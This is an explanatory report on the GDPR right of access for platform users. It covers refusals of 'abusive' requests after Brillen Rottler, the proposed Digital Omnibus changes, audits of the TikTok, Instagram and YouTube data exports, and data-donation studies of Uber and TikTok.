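Facebook cited the privacy of people who had not consented as a reason to stop an outside research project. Volunteers for the Ad Observatory, run by researchers at New York University, installed a browser extension that copied the political adverts Facebook showed them and its explanation of why they saw each one. On 3 August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the researchers behind the project, including Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, which also cut them off from Facebook's own research tools.

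In a statement titled *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy*, Facebook objected that the extension collected usernames and links to profiles, including those of people who had not installed it or agreed to it. The previous autumn, Facebook had asked the team to stop. The company also cited its obligations under an order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which had fined it $5 billion in 2019 over its handling of users' data.

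Two days later Samuel Levine, acting head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, that the order did not prevent Facebook from making exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. The company had by then conceded that the order had not required the ban. Levine added that the FTC does not settle individual disputes of this kind, but hoped Facebook was not using privacy as a "pretext" for other aims.

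Facebook had some reason to worry about other people's data. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, an app installed by about 300,000 people collected data on up to 87 million, most of them users' friends. An extension that copied friends' posts could have done the same on a smaller scale. In this case, however, Facebook had told the news site Protocol earlier in 2021 that its concern was advertisers' data. The browser maker Mozilla reviewed the extension's code and found that it did not collect personal posts or information about users' friends.

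Advertisers pay to put their names in front of strangers, so a copy of the advert does them little harm. Even if the data had occasionally included a private individual's name, Facebook could have required the researchers to remove that field. The GDPR did not govern the dispute, but Facebook's argument would have had trouble satisfying the EDPB's first step, and the ban went much further than the second step would have allowed. This does not prove what Facebook's motive was.

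A user who makes an access request in Europe doesn't have to prove a motive either, because the controller has to show who would be harmed and how. The toy platform could show this for Carla, for the person who reported the user, and for friends whose private messages were about to go to a stranger. It could not show it for the user's own interest labels or experiment group, and it would struggle to for most of the impression log. The log names the people who made A and B, but the platform had already shown the user those names.

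## Refusal, delay and the dispute over a request's purpose

Even when an access request threatens no trade secret or other person's privacy, a platform can still answer it late, answer only part of it, or reject it. Companies have long complained that some people abuse such requests, and in March 2026 the CJEU ruled that a controller may sometimes refuse even a person's first request. EU lawmakers are now negotiating over whether to make refusals easier.

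### From the request to the courtroom

Suppose the user of the toy platform asks for their data on 1 March. Article 12 of the GDPR, which sets the procedure, does not require the request to take any special form. If the platform has reasonable doubts about who the user is, it may ask for more information, but it can usually confirm their identity by having them log in. The EDPB accepts in its access guidelines that the time limit for responding may pause while a controller waits for proof of identity, as long as it asked promptly.

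Otherwise the platform has one month, until 1 April. It can take two further months, until 1 June, if the complexity or number of requests makes this necessary, but it must announce and explain the extension by 1 April. The EDPB thinks a sudden wave of requests can justify an extension, though it expects organisations that handle a lot of data to prepare for one. A campaign that sends hundreds of requests in the same week may therefore have to wait until June. If the platform refuses a request, it must tell the user by 1 April and explain that they can complain or sue.

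Up to this point the platform bears almost all the burden. It has to search its systems and pay its staff, and it can't charge for the first copy. An incomplete answer shifts the burden to the user. Someone who receives their likes but no impression log has to notice the gap, guess whether the platform keeps a readable log, which the platform already knows, and write again.

A complaint to a supervisory authority is free, but it can take years. Users can complain in their own country, and the local authority passes a cross-border case to the authority where the company has its main EU office. In August 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation, complained to Austria's authority about cookie banners on the website of VRT, the Flemish public broadcaster, on behalf of a visitor to the site. The Belgian authority, which led the case, wanted to dismiss the complaint as an abuse of rights, but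 the Austrian authority objected. Almost five years after the complaint was filed, the EDPB (2026) ordered the Belgian authority to examine it on its merits.

The user can also sue the platform directly in their own country, without complaining first, as Danny Mekić did with X. Most people would want a lawyer, and in many countries the losing side also pays part of the winner's costs. A successful user may get compensation. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), a case about an optician's newsletter, the CJEU confirmed that a breach of the right of access can itself justify damages, including for uncertainty about whether a company has processed someone's data. But the person has to prove that they suffered harm, which would be difficult for someone who only wanted to know why one item was ranked above another.

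Article 80 of the GDPR lets a person authorise a non-profit organisation to complain or sue for them, and to claim compensation if national law allows it. The organisation must have public-interest aims in its statutes and be active in data protection, so noyb qualifies and most universities probably would not. Article 80 does not cover the access request itself, but a representative can send one under ordinary national rules on powers of attorney.

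Under Article 80(2), member states may also let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, wants to make this compulsory throughout the EU. An organisation could then challenge a platform's incomplete download tool without finding a user willing to authorise it.

### Why someone is asking

In 2023 the CJEU ruled in FT v DW that a dental patient in Germany was entitled to a free copy of their records, which the dentist had wanted them to pay for. The patient suspected mistakes in their treatment and wanted the records for a possible malpractice claim, not to check how the dentist handled their data. MediaLaws' *Can the right of access be abused?* explains that the court found nothing in Articles 12 or 15 that requires people to give a reason, and held that a purpose unrelated to data protection does not justify a refusal.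 On that basis, a user could ask a video platform for their viewing history out of curiosity, for a dissertation, or as evidence in a divorce.

The German court in that case had told the CJEU that the patient's request was not abusive, so the judges did not have to say what would count as abuse. They had to address that question in Brillen Rottler. According to the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026), a man living in Austria subscribed to a family-run German optician's newsletter and sent the company an access request thirteen days later. The company refused, citing reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters suggesting that he routinely subscribed to companies' newsletters, requested his data and then claimed compensation. He denied any abuse and demanded at least €1,000.

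The CJEU held that a controller may treat even a first request as "excessive" under Article 12(5), and therefore refuse it or charge a fee. The controller must show, from all the circumstances, that the person did not want to learn about the processing and check that it was lawful. It must also show an abusive intention, such as artificially creating the conditions for a compensation claim. A public record of many requests followed by claims can support that conclusion, but A&O Shearman's *Abusive DSARs after Brillen Rottler and the EDPB’s VRT/NOYB decision* notes that it is not enough on its own.

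In July 2026 the local court in Arnsberg applied this test and sided with the optician. The judge did not believe that a man in Austria wanted the newsletter, because it advertised discounts at branches in North Rhine-Westphalia and the online shop delivered only within Germany. He had also given his full name when the company needed only an email address, and he missed a hearing the court had ordered him to attend.

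Some of the court's other reasons are weaker. It held against him that he had faxed the request under a full letterhead, which many people would consider ordinary politeness, and that he had never complained to a supervisory authority. The GDPR lets people sue without complaining first, and they might well prefer to, given how long the VRT complaint took.

Lawyers disagree about how much of the test depends on intention. A&O Shearman think the controller must separately prove that the request does not serve the purpose of the right and that the person meant to abuse it. According to MediaLaws' analysis, the test depends almost entirely on intention, because almost any access request tells the person something about how a company uses their data and so formally serves the right's purpose. The optician could prove its customer's intention because he had a record of similar cases. A platform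 would find it much harder to prove the intention of hundreds of people who had never sued anyone.

### Whether a research campaign could count as abuse

Suppose a university recruits 500 users of the toy platform, sends them a template letter, and asks them to request their impression logs and donate copies. The platform receives 500 nearly identical letters in one week. The CJEU's press release lists circumstances a court should consider, including why the person provided the data and how long they waited before asking for it.

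| Circumstance | Newsletter subscriber | Volunteer with an old account | Volunteer who joined for the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for giving the data | A newsletter he had little use for | To watch videos | To have data to request |
| Wait before the request | 13 days | Several years | Perhaps two weeks |
| Similar requests elsewhere | Many, followed by compensation claims | Few or none | Few or none |
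| What they hoped to get | At least €1,000 | A copy to read and donate | A copy to donate |

A platform probably could not refuse a request from a volunteer with an old account. They want to see what the platform recorded about them, and under FT v DW it does not matter that they also want to help a study. A volunteer who joined the platform for the study seems more like the newsletter subscriber, because they created the data in order to request it. But the platform would still have to prove an abusive intention, and wanting to find out how it treats new users is hard to describe as abusive. If the university paid its volunteers, the platform would probably cite this as evidence of abuse, although the payment would not depend on the platform breaking the law.

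The CJEU gives creating a compensation claim as one example of an abusive intention. A&O Shearman mention another, which is trying to harm a company by running up its costs. Organisers who urged volunteers to flood a platform with requests until it changed its algorithm would give the platform evidence of an abusive intention.

Frequent requests are probably a bigger risk for serious researchers. A study of how feeds change might need a fresh copy from each volunteer every month, and under Article 12(5), repetition is the typical sign of an excessive request. The volunteers could reply that each copy contains a month of new records. On services covered by the Digital Markets Act, they could instead use its continuous transfers for the data those transfers include.

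The EDPB's decision on VRT is the best support for organised campaigns so far. According to A&O Shearman, noyb had selected websites by fixed criteria, used automated tools and represented one of its own trainees, a non-native speaker of Dutch who had visited a Dutch-language site from Austria. The EDPB still found no abuse. It considered professional help consistent with the purpose of Article 80 and noted that nobody had shown that noyb or the trainee wanted compensation. The decision concerned complaints, but the GDPR uses the same words, "manifestly unfounded or excessive", for complaints an authority may reject and access requests a controller may refuse.

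A platform could still try the argument in court, because the EDPB can bind supervisory authorities but not judges. In March 2025, a Brussels court overturned the Belgian authority's decision in a very similar noyb case for failing to find abuse, which was largely why the authority had proposed to dismiss the VRT complaint. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*, calls the EDPB's decision unwelcome news for businesses.

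### What the Commission wants to change

In November 2025, four months before Brillen Rottler, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Article 12(5) of the GDPR currently covers requests that are excessive "in particular because of their repetitive character". According to Mondaq, the Commission would add a second example for access requests, where someone "abuses" their GDPR rights for a purpose that has nothing to do with protecting their data.

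It is unclear whether such a purpose would be enough to make a request abusive. If "abuses" keeps its ordinary legal meaning, a controller would still have to prove something like the newsletter scheme, and the amendment would mostly codify Brillen Rottler. If having another purpose counts as abuse in itself, the amendment would reverse FT v DW.

| Request | Current law | Proposal, if abuse needs separate proof | Proposal, if another purpose is enough |
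|---|---|---|---|
| A viewer suspects that the platform misuses their data | Must answer | Must answer | Must answer |
| A patient prepares a malpractice claim | Must answer | Must answer | May refuse |
| A volunteer donates an impression log to a study of politics | Must answer | Must answer | May refuse |
| Someone subscribes to a newsletter to provoke a claim | May refuse | May refuse | May refuse |

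Mondaq's summary supports the milder reading, because the exemption applies only where there is an abuse and the controller still carries the burden of proof. However, the proposal's preamble would lower that burden, so that controllers would have to establish abuse only to a "reasonable level". This could matter as much to researchers as the definition does. A platform that received 500 template letters might send back 500 template refusals, and each volunteer would then have to complain or sue. If one in ten did, the university's sample would shrink to 50 unusually persistent people.

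The EU's data protection regulators want the Commission to drop the reference to purpose. In a joint opinion, the EDPB and EDPS (2026) agree that companies need legal clarity about abusive requests, but think that using the right for purposes other than data protection should play no part in defining abuse.

### Four workplace cases, argued again

The Commission did not carry out a full impact assessment of the package. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec tried to fill part of this gap. They took four workplace cases that had ended in regulatory enforcement or a successful claim and examined how each might have turned out under the proposed rules.

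Two of the cases involve the drivers who used access requests to learn how Uber's and Ola's software managed them. The study concludes that under the amended Article 12(5), the companies could have argued that the drivers were collecting evidence for an employment dispute. To obtain records the companies already held, the drivers might then have had to narrow their requests, get legal help or challenge the refusal separately. Having to narrow a request is also an obstacle for users of recommender systems, because they can't easily name a record that only the platform knows exists.

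The study also covers a proposed change to Article 22. When courts assess whether automating a decision was necessary, they can currently ask whether a human could have made it equally well. Under the proposal, the existence of a human alternative would no longer be enough to show that automation was unnecessary. Ponce Del Castillo and Le Bonniec apply this to the Uber drivers who lost their accounts over suspected fraud. They think the change would have made it easier for Uber to argue that its contract with the drivers required automated fraud detection.

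These are legal arguments about what might have happened, and the access case is less clear-cut than the study suggests. Even a judge who read the amendment broadly could regard the drivers' wish to know how software used their data as a data protection purpose. The amendment would be more dangerous for workers who want ordinary records for another kind of claim, such as login times to prove unpaid overtime. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung describes an Italian platform worker who obtained evidence through an access request and became the first in the country to win recognition as an employee. Some legal systems have no procedure for making the other side disclose documents before trial, so people use the right of access instead.

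### Costs to companies

The law firm HSF Kramer describes the same practice from the employer's perspective, reporting that French employees increasingly use access requests as "fishing expeditions" to gain leverage in disputes. A request costs the sender almost nothing, but the company may have to search years of emails and black out other people's names. It can't recover the expense of this work from someone who wants the data only to negotiate a better settlement.

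The Commission estimates that the package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers all its measures, of which access requests are a small part.

Companies also have reason to doubt that Brillen Rottler solves their problem. A&O Shearman advise most of them to answer a suspicious request first and raise abuse later if the person sues, because a mistaken refusal could lead to a regulator's investigation and a damages claim. Companies that follow this advice save little money from the defence. This supports clearer rules on proof, and perhaps letting controllers charge for very large searches, but it does little to justify a test based on purpose, because a search costs the same whether the person wants to correct an error or win a lawsuit.

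*Beyond Simplification* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, argues that the GDPR changes are far more than a simplification and that several would lower the level of protection and make enforcement harder. The amendment is difficult to justify as a response to fraud, because the optician won against the newsletter subscriber under the existing law. A new rule would mainly affect people whom companies can't currently refuse, and many of them have an honest reason for asking.

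The Commission also wants the package to define "scientific research" in the GDPR for the first time. This matters to university researchers because the definition would help determine who benefits from the law's lighter rules for research. *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) reports that the two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file have proposed opposing definitions. Aura Salla's follows an international template for research and development, while Marina Kaljurand's covers only autonomous work in the public interest. An academic audit of a video platform should fit either definition, but a consultancy's audit of feeds for paying clients might not fit Kaljurand's.

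### Where the negotiations stand

Parliament and the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, must agree on a text before anything changes. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the Council's first compromise appeared to remove the Commission's proposed changes to the definition of personal data, the definition of research and the structure of Article 22. EDRi does not list the amendment on access requests among those removals. Svenskt Näringsliv, Sweden's main employers' federation, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

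The Council settled its position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that Germany had wanted an impact assessment first. The position keeps the existing definition of personal data but adds rules on pseudonymised data. Platforms might argue that embeddings stored under an internal number belong to this category.

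The joint draft report that Salla and Kaljurand published in Parliament in June 2026 largely keeps an earlier draft's safeguards for people's data rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reports that the earlier draft would have strengthened privacy protections and reversed some of the Commission's relief for companies. Members have since tabled many amendments, and noyb's *Ranking* covers more than 1,000 on the GDPR and online privacy rules alone. The wording of Article 12(5) could therefore still change in either direction. Rudl expects Parliament to agree its position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the Council will negotiate a final text with the Commission. Until a new law takes effect, a platform that wants to refuse a first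 request because of its purpose has to meet the Brillen Rottler test.

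## What platforms hand over in practice

On the largest platforms, a user can usually make an access request by pressing a button in the settings, and often receives a data download package within minutes. Finding out what the platform left out is much harder, because the user has nothing to compare the file with.

In *Setting the Course, but Forgetting to Steer* (2026), Karnam, Dash and colleagues examined the data exports from TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. They ran automated accounts, recorded what the accounts watched and liked, and checked each platform's exports against the recordings. They also collected files from 80 real users and surveyed 400 people about how clear the exports were.

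### What the files contain

The three services offer similar feeds of short videos, so one might expect similar files. In December 2024 they differed a great deal.

| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing history | About 6 months for some users, 15 for others | Two weeks at most | The whole life of the account |
| Details of each video | Link and time | Author's name and time | Title, link, channel and time |
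| Searches | Included | Included | Included |
| Likes | Link and time | Link, author and time | Only in the wider Google export |
| Interest labels | Included | Included | Missing |
| Adverts seen | Mixed in with other videos | A separate list of advertisers and times | Marked in the viewing history |
| Activity on other sites and apps | Included | Included | Missing |
| Version meant for people | Plain text | Web page | Web page |

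All three also offer a version meant for software, in formats such as JSON, which stores each entry as a set of labelled values.

Small differences in the fields each platform exports affect what users can find out. An Instagram user could see who made a video and when they watched it, but without a link they might not know which of that creator's videos it was. A TikTok user would have the link but no title or author, so they would have to open the videos one by one. YouTube's entries are the most informative, but its export has no interest labels.

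The fields that Karnam and colleagues list do not include a video's position in the feed, its ranking score or the reason the platform recommended it. None of the three exports contains the targeting criteria behind a particular advert, although TikTok shows reasons for adverts in its app. Instagram's export does list advertisers that used data about the person to reach them, and whether they used a customer list, an earlier interaction or a shop visit.

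It is less clear whether the files include videos the user scrolled past. In a feed that plays one video at a time, a viewing history could also serve as an impression log if it recorded videos the user skipped after a second. The researchers' automated accounts watched every video for at least 15 seconds, so the experiment did not test this. YouTube's homepage offers a page of videos to choose from, so a history of what someone played there does not include the ones they ignored.

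### Checking the files against a recording

Between October and December 2024, the researchers ran nearly thirty viewing sessions on each platform. In each session, a program controlling a desktop browser played 20 to 25 videos for 15 to 60 seconds each and liked some at random. The researchers saved the traffic between the browser and the platform, requested the account's data, and compared the two records.

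They measured completeness as the share of recorded activity that appeared in the export. For correctness they used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of entries that two lists share by the number of distinct entries across both. If the recording had 20 videos and the export contained 19 of them and nothing else, the score would be 19 ÷ 20, or 95%. They also requested the same account's data several times to see whether later exports still included old entries.

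| | TikTok | Instagram | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded activity found in the export | 100% | Everything from the home feed, but no views of reels | 99.5% |
| Match between viewing records | 100% | 91% | 99.5% |
| Error in recorded times | Up to 5 seconds | Up to a minute | Up to 5 seconds |
| Entries lost between two exports | None | 6% of likes | 12% of viewing history |

The most serious failure is that Instagram's export left out every reel the account had watched. Reels are the app's feed of short videos, the part most like TikTok. The export did include the account's likes on reels, so someone who watched 500 reels and liked three would find a record of only those three.

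Instagram's figure is 91% because its entries identify a video by the author's username, so they stop matching when the author changes that name or deletes the account. YouTube's losses built up over time. Nearly 62% of the entries that disappeared between its first and third exports were adverts, and the rest were videos that no longer existed on the platform. A user who wants proof of having seen a video may need to request their data before the video is removed.

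In the files from real users, TikTok was less consistent than its perfect score suggests. The 80 volunteers came from eight countries, four of them in the EU. Karnam and colleagues looked at 49 who had used TikTok for at least 450 days, so that all had had time to build up a long history. Some received about 180 days of viewing and search records and others about 455, and the length varied even between users in the same country, in both Germany and France. On Instagram, the viewing history usually covered about 6 or 13 days, and the period changed between requests from the same account.

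TikTok's 100% means that its export included everything the automated account did in the browser. The export may still have omitted labels, predictions or test groups stored on TikTok's servers, which the researchers could not see in browser traffic. They also tested only one automated account per platform, on a desktop computer. They had no recordings of the real users' activity, so they could measure how far back each history went but not whether it was accurate.

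### Whether people can read them

The 400 people in the survey lived in Germany, France, Italy and Spain. About 72% knew about the right of access, and 29% of them had used it. A fifth of the reasons people gave for requesting their data involved taking part in a research study. The researchers recruited participants through Prolific, a website where many such studies find volunteers, so the general public probably has less experience with data requests.

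Participants saw examples from the three exports side by side, without the platforms' names, and ranked them on four qualities that the GDPR requires. These are the shares who put each platform's export first overall:

| | Instagram | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and plain language | 55% | 25% | 20% |
| Intelligible | 63% | About 18% | About 18% |
| Transparent | 46% | 19% | 35% |
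| Concise | 43% | 35% | 22% |

Participants rated Instagram's export best on every measure, although it had the least complete viewing history of the three platforms, and they rated the platform with the most reliable file poorly. But they were judging how examples looked and did not have to use a file to find anything out. Instagram's export could be the clearest of the three and still be hard to understand.

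The researchers then designed their own layouts with the help of a language model, and 200 new participants preferred them to the best existing version in 44 of 52 comparisons. Better presentation explains only part of this preference, because the new viewing history also included how long the person watched, what percentage of the video they saw and which device they used. The YouTube entry it was compared with has none of these details, so a platform would have to release more data to match it.

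Participants wanted a concise file to leave out unimportant details and a transparent one to disclose everything, and no single file can do both. The researchers responded with a browser extension that offers a short summary, the raw data and a version with explanations. In a complaint about TikTok, noyb (2025) gives a legal argument for such explanations. It says that raw data must be clear to an average member of the platform's audience and that vague words like "could" do not meet this standard.

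### The streaming complaints of 2019

Regulators had been dealing with incomplete exports for years before this audit. In January 2019 noyb filed complaints about eight streaming services: Amazon Prime, Apple Music, DAZN, Flimmit, Netflix, SoundCloud, Spotify and YouTube. Fortune (2019) reported that DAZN and SoundCloud had ignored data requests. The larger services had automated systems, but according to noyb's *Netflix, Spotify & YouTube*, none of these systems supplied all the relevant data, and most users received raw data without learning who else had it.

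Exports have become quicker since then, but the same information is still missing. When Karnam and colleagues requested data, TikTok's file was ready immediately and the other two platforms' files usually took 10 to 15 minutes. None of the three files included information on what the platform used the data for, who received it, or how long the platform would keep it.

| Service | Outcome |
|---|---|
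| Spotify | Fine of 58 million kronor in June 2023, upheld in June 2025; full access ordered on the Austrian complaint |
| Netflix | Fine of €4.75 million, announced in December 2024 |
| YouTube | Full access ordered in August 2025 |
| DAZN | One complaint partly successful, another closed with a different outcome |
| Flimmit | Complaint lost |
| Amazon, Apple and SoundCloud | Still pending in early 2026 |

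The last three rows come from noyb's own list of its cases.

Spotify's case best shows how an export tool can mislead people. Sweden's supervisory authority, IMY, describes a system with three layers in its *Final decision under the General Data Protection Regulation* (2023). The download button supplied only the data that Spotify considered most relevant. Users had to request technical logs separately, which took two to four weeks, and had to ask specifically for anything else, such as an email exchange. A Dutch user noticed for himself that his first file was incomplete. When the logs arrived, some fields were encrypted and there was no guide to the rest. An Austrian complainant received only the first layer of data.

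IMY accepted that a company may divide its answer in this way, provided it makes the division clear and lets people request every layer from the start. In 2018 Spotify had not made the division clear enough, so IMY ordered it to give the Austrian complainant all his data. IMY imposed the fine for other reasons: Spotify's information about purposes, recipients and storage was too general, and by default it explained its technical logs only in English. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that a Stockholm appeal court confirmed the fine in 2025. Since October 2022 users have been able to request the logs and a longer listening history through the download tool.

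EDPB's *IMY issues an administrative fine against Spotify for shortcomings regarding transparency* reports that IMY found Spotify provides the personal data it processes when people ask for it. This finding is limited because the authority examined Spotify's procedures but did not check which data the company held or compare its exports with the internal register of processing that the GDPR requires.

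The Netflix fine was also about explanations. The Dutch authority found that the company had not adequately told customers what it did with their data (noyb, 2024). EDPB's *Dutch SA fines Netflix for not properly informing customers* lists the right of access among the provisions involved. Netflix challenged the fine, according to heise's *Netflix must pay million-euro fine*.

YouTube's case took the longest of the three. In October 2018 an Austrian user asked for all his data, including cookies and advertising profiles. Google sent him to its online tools and privacy policy, and he downloaded eight files. noyb's *C014 YouTube LLC (USA)*, a log of the case, records years of argument over whether Ireland or Austria should handle the complaint. Austria's authority decided it on 7 August 2025, more than six and a half years after noyb filed it. noyb (2025) reported that Google had withheld much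 of the data, as well as information about purposes, storage periods, recipients and tracking cookies. The company had four weeks to comply or appeal.

Austria's authority also objected to the file formats, including JSON, because they are designed for machines (PPC Land's report on the decision). IMY had taken the view that both people and computers can read JSON. The difference is smaller in practice because both authorities expect a company to explain technical data. A platform that sends an embedding without an explanation would have trouble satisfying either of them.

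### Schrems v Meta

The strongest order for full access came from a court rather than a regulator. Max Schrems, the Austrian lawyer who founded noyb, began seeking his complete Facebook data in 2011 and sued in 2014. The Austrian Supreme Court (2025) gave its final judgment on 26 November 2025.

Meta had answered Schrems's latest request by referring him to its online tools. The lower courts found as a fact that these gave him only the part of his data that Meta considered "relevant and interesting for the user". Meta argued that Article 15 does not cover everything it processes about someone, that its data policy already supplied the information, and that the request was excessive and "just a game" for Schrems.

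The judges rejected all of this. They held that a list of examples of where to find information is not a clear and accessible answer, and that a person does not have to accept only the data a company thinks will interest them. They left open whether a download tool could satisfy Article 15 on its own if it were complete.

Meta's most specific objection to disclosure concerned its "Why Am I Seeing This Ad" feature. Schrems had clicked on it so quickly and so often that Facebook temporarily blocked it for him. Meta objected to disclosing the clicks that had triggered the block, saying this would affect other users' security. The Austrian Supreme Court found no support for this in the established facts. It accepted that other people's rights can justify leaving out particular items, but held that Meta could not rely on a general reference to those rights when it had never offered the full data.

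The judgment requires more than Meta's tool offered, and more information about the origin of data than the decisions on Spotify and YouTube required.

| | What the user had received | What the authority or court ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Spotify, Austrian complaint | The data Spotify considered most relevant | All personal data, apart from legal exceptions, with the information Article 15 requires |
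| YouTube | Eight files, online tools and a privacy policy | All personal data in an understandable form, with purposes, recipients, storage periods and sources |
| Meta | The data Meta considered relevant, plus a list of companies that had sent it data | All personal data, with its purposes, recipients and origin; a list of senders is not enough without the data each one sent |

Meta had until 31 December 2025 to comply. noyb's *Austrian Supreme Court* (2025) predicts "unprecedented access to the inner workings of Meta". That may be right for Schrems's own data, since the court's broad definition of personal data includes information Meta derives by processing other data. But, as the court pointed out, he had not asked for the logic behind automated decisions. The order would let him see a stored interest label or prediction about him, but it gives him no right to learn how Facebook ranked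 his feed.

The case also did not test a serious claim of secrecy. noyb reports that Meta's trade-secret arguments failed because the company had not properly made them. Another platform could identify a particular record, explain the danger of releasing it and ask for confidential review. Schrems won, but the litigation had cost more than €200,000 and he received €500 in damages, which will also discourage others from bringing similar cases.

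### Why a record is missing

A record may be missing from an export for three reasons: the law may not require the platform to provide it, the platform may have withheld it, or the platform may not have kept it. The user's remedy depends on the reason. Suing for ranking weights as personal data would probably fail, but suing for a log that the platform still holds might succeed. If the platform has deleted the log, a lawsuit cannot recover it.

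TikTok, Instagram and YouTube all show people how much time they spend on the service, but Karnam and colleagues found no such figure in the exports. Unless the app calculates this figure on the phone and never sends it to the company, the platform has the data and has left it out. The likes missing from YouTube's export are a milder case, because users can get them by requesting the wider Google export, if they know to look there.

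TikTok gives some users 455 days of viewing history and others only 180, and the reason can't be determined from the files. The company may hold 455 days of records for everyone and give some users incomplete copies. It may instead delete some users' records earlier, in which case those users have received everything that remains.

Similarly, a recorded like on an Instagram reel proves that Instagram linked the account to that reel, but the platform could still have discarded the list of other reels it showed, or kept only a Bloom filter of them.

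| Missing from the exports | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| Ranking weights and code | The law does not treat them as the user's personal data |
| Time spent on the service | Withheld, if the company's servers hold it |
| Instagram's views of reels | Withheld or not kept |
| TikTok's older viewing history, for some users | Withheld or not kept |
| YouTube's interest labels | Withheld, or YouTube represents interests only as embeddings |
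| Videos scrolled past and their positions | Unknown, since some may be in the viewing history |
| Ranking scores and candidate sets | Legally disputed, and probably short-lived |

Disclosing storage periods would settle many of these cases. If TikTok stated that it keeps viewing records for 455 days, a user whose file covered only 180 would know that something was wrong. Article 15 already entitles people to the storage period or the criteria for setting it, but all three exports omitted this information. General privacy policies rarely provide it. Google's policy said only that users can delete some data whenever they like, that Google deletes other data automatically and that it keeps some for longer. The Austrian authority did not accept this as an answer.

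A user can write back and ask whether the platform keeps a log of the reels it showed them, and for how long. If the platform says it does not, the user cannot check, but a supervisory authority can demand the company's records of data processing, inspect its databases and compare both with the file the user received.

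## What auditors can and cannot learn from data users obtain

Unlike a supervisory authority, an independent auditor has no power to inspect a platform's databases. But the auditor can ask many users to share the files they have received and analyse them together, which researchers call data donation. In a survey cited by Karnam and colleagues, 86% of researchers had concerns about the reliability of such files. More reliable files would help, but they would still describe only the people who donated them and leave out most of the ranking process.

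### From one file to a dataset

Suppose a university wants to know whether the toy platform shows young adults more dieting videos than it shows older people. A typical study has six steps:

1. The researchers recruit volunteers, get their consent and ask for facts that may not be in the file, such as their age group.
2. Each volunteer requests their data, usually through the platform's download tool.
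3. Software on the volunteer's device removes what the study does not need.
4. The volunteer checks what is left and donates it.
5. The researchers remove fakes and duplicates, pool the files, and add details such as each video's topic, because an export may contain only links.
6. They analyse the pooled data, in this case by comparing the proportion of dieting videos in the two age groups.

*Participant-Mediated Collection of Sensitive Digital Trace Data* (2026) describes CANDOR, a system for running such studies. Volunteers choose which platforms, types of data and dates to share, and CANDOR stores these choices with their data. If a volunteer's data contains no searches from March, researchers can check whether the volunteer excluded them or they are missing for another reason.

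### What drivers' files showed about Uber

Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, made the access requests for the 258 Uber drivers in the study by Binns and colleagues. The researchers pooled records of 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024 to find out what happened after Uber introduced dynamic pricing in the UK in 2023.

Uber used to keep a fixed share of each fare, most recently 25%. Under dynamic pricing, the passenger's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip. Uber also removed fares from drivers' weekly earnings reports and bars drivers from asking passengers what they paid. But the files drivers obtained through access requests still contained the fares, which the app no longer showed them. The files did not link payments to trips, so the researchers matched them by time.

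| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Drivers' average hourly pay, including waiting time | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| What Uber kept after paying the driver, per hour on a trip | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after it and adjust for inflation. The last row compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024.

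Uber's average share remained stable, as the company had said, but it now took a larger share of the fare on expensive trips, more than half in some cases, and lost money on others. A weekly average hides this pattern, so the drivers needed trip-by-trip records to find it. Of the 114 drivers with records for both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change.

The researchers also tested whether past trips could still predict pay. They trained a model on one year's trips, using more than 60 variables such as distance and time of day, and applied it to the next year's. The 2021 model explained about 84% of the variation in pay in 2022. The 2022 model did far worse in 2023 than guessing the average, but the 2023 model worked well again in 2024. This fits the drivers' complaint that they could no longer predict a trip's pay from experience. However, the 2019 model had also failed in 2020,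 when the pandemic disrupted travel, so auditors can infer from a failed prediction that something changed, but not what it was.

Binns and colleagues attribute the new variation in Uber's share directly to dynamic pricing, but they do not do the same for the fall in hourly pay, because passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers may have changed at the same time. Drivers who already had problems with Uber may also have been more likely to sign up for the study.

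For a year from February 2022, the "original fare" in the study's files did not match what the passenger had paid. The researchers noticed the change when they checked the field with drivers, and they left that year out of their analysis of Uber's share. An auditor who had only the files might have reported a large change in commission that never happened.

Uber's system suits this method because every trip produces a fare and a payment, which an auditor can compare without knowing the formula. A feed has no equally obvious measure of what the platform did to the user.

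### Two studies of TikTok's feed

*Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth et al., 2023) is based on files collected from 347 TikTok users in early 2022. The researchers paid $5 for a viewing history and usually $1 for each further type of data. The histories covered 9.2 million views but contained only links and start times, so the researchers estimated how long someone watched a video from when the next one started, and treated gaps of more than 105 seconds as breaks. They collected public details, such as length and hashtags, for 83% of the videos. The rest had been deleted or belonged to accounts that had become private.

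Donors watched 45% of videos to the end, and that proportion barely changed over 120 days of use. The average number of videos they watched daily rose from 107 on the first day to more than 200 after 80 days. Only about 10% of views were of videos from accounts the donor already followed. This proportion also stayed flat, although the average number of followed accounts grew from 40 to 350.

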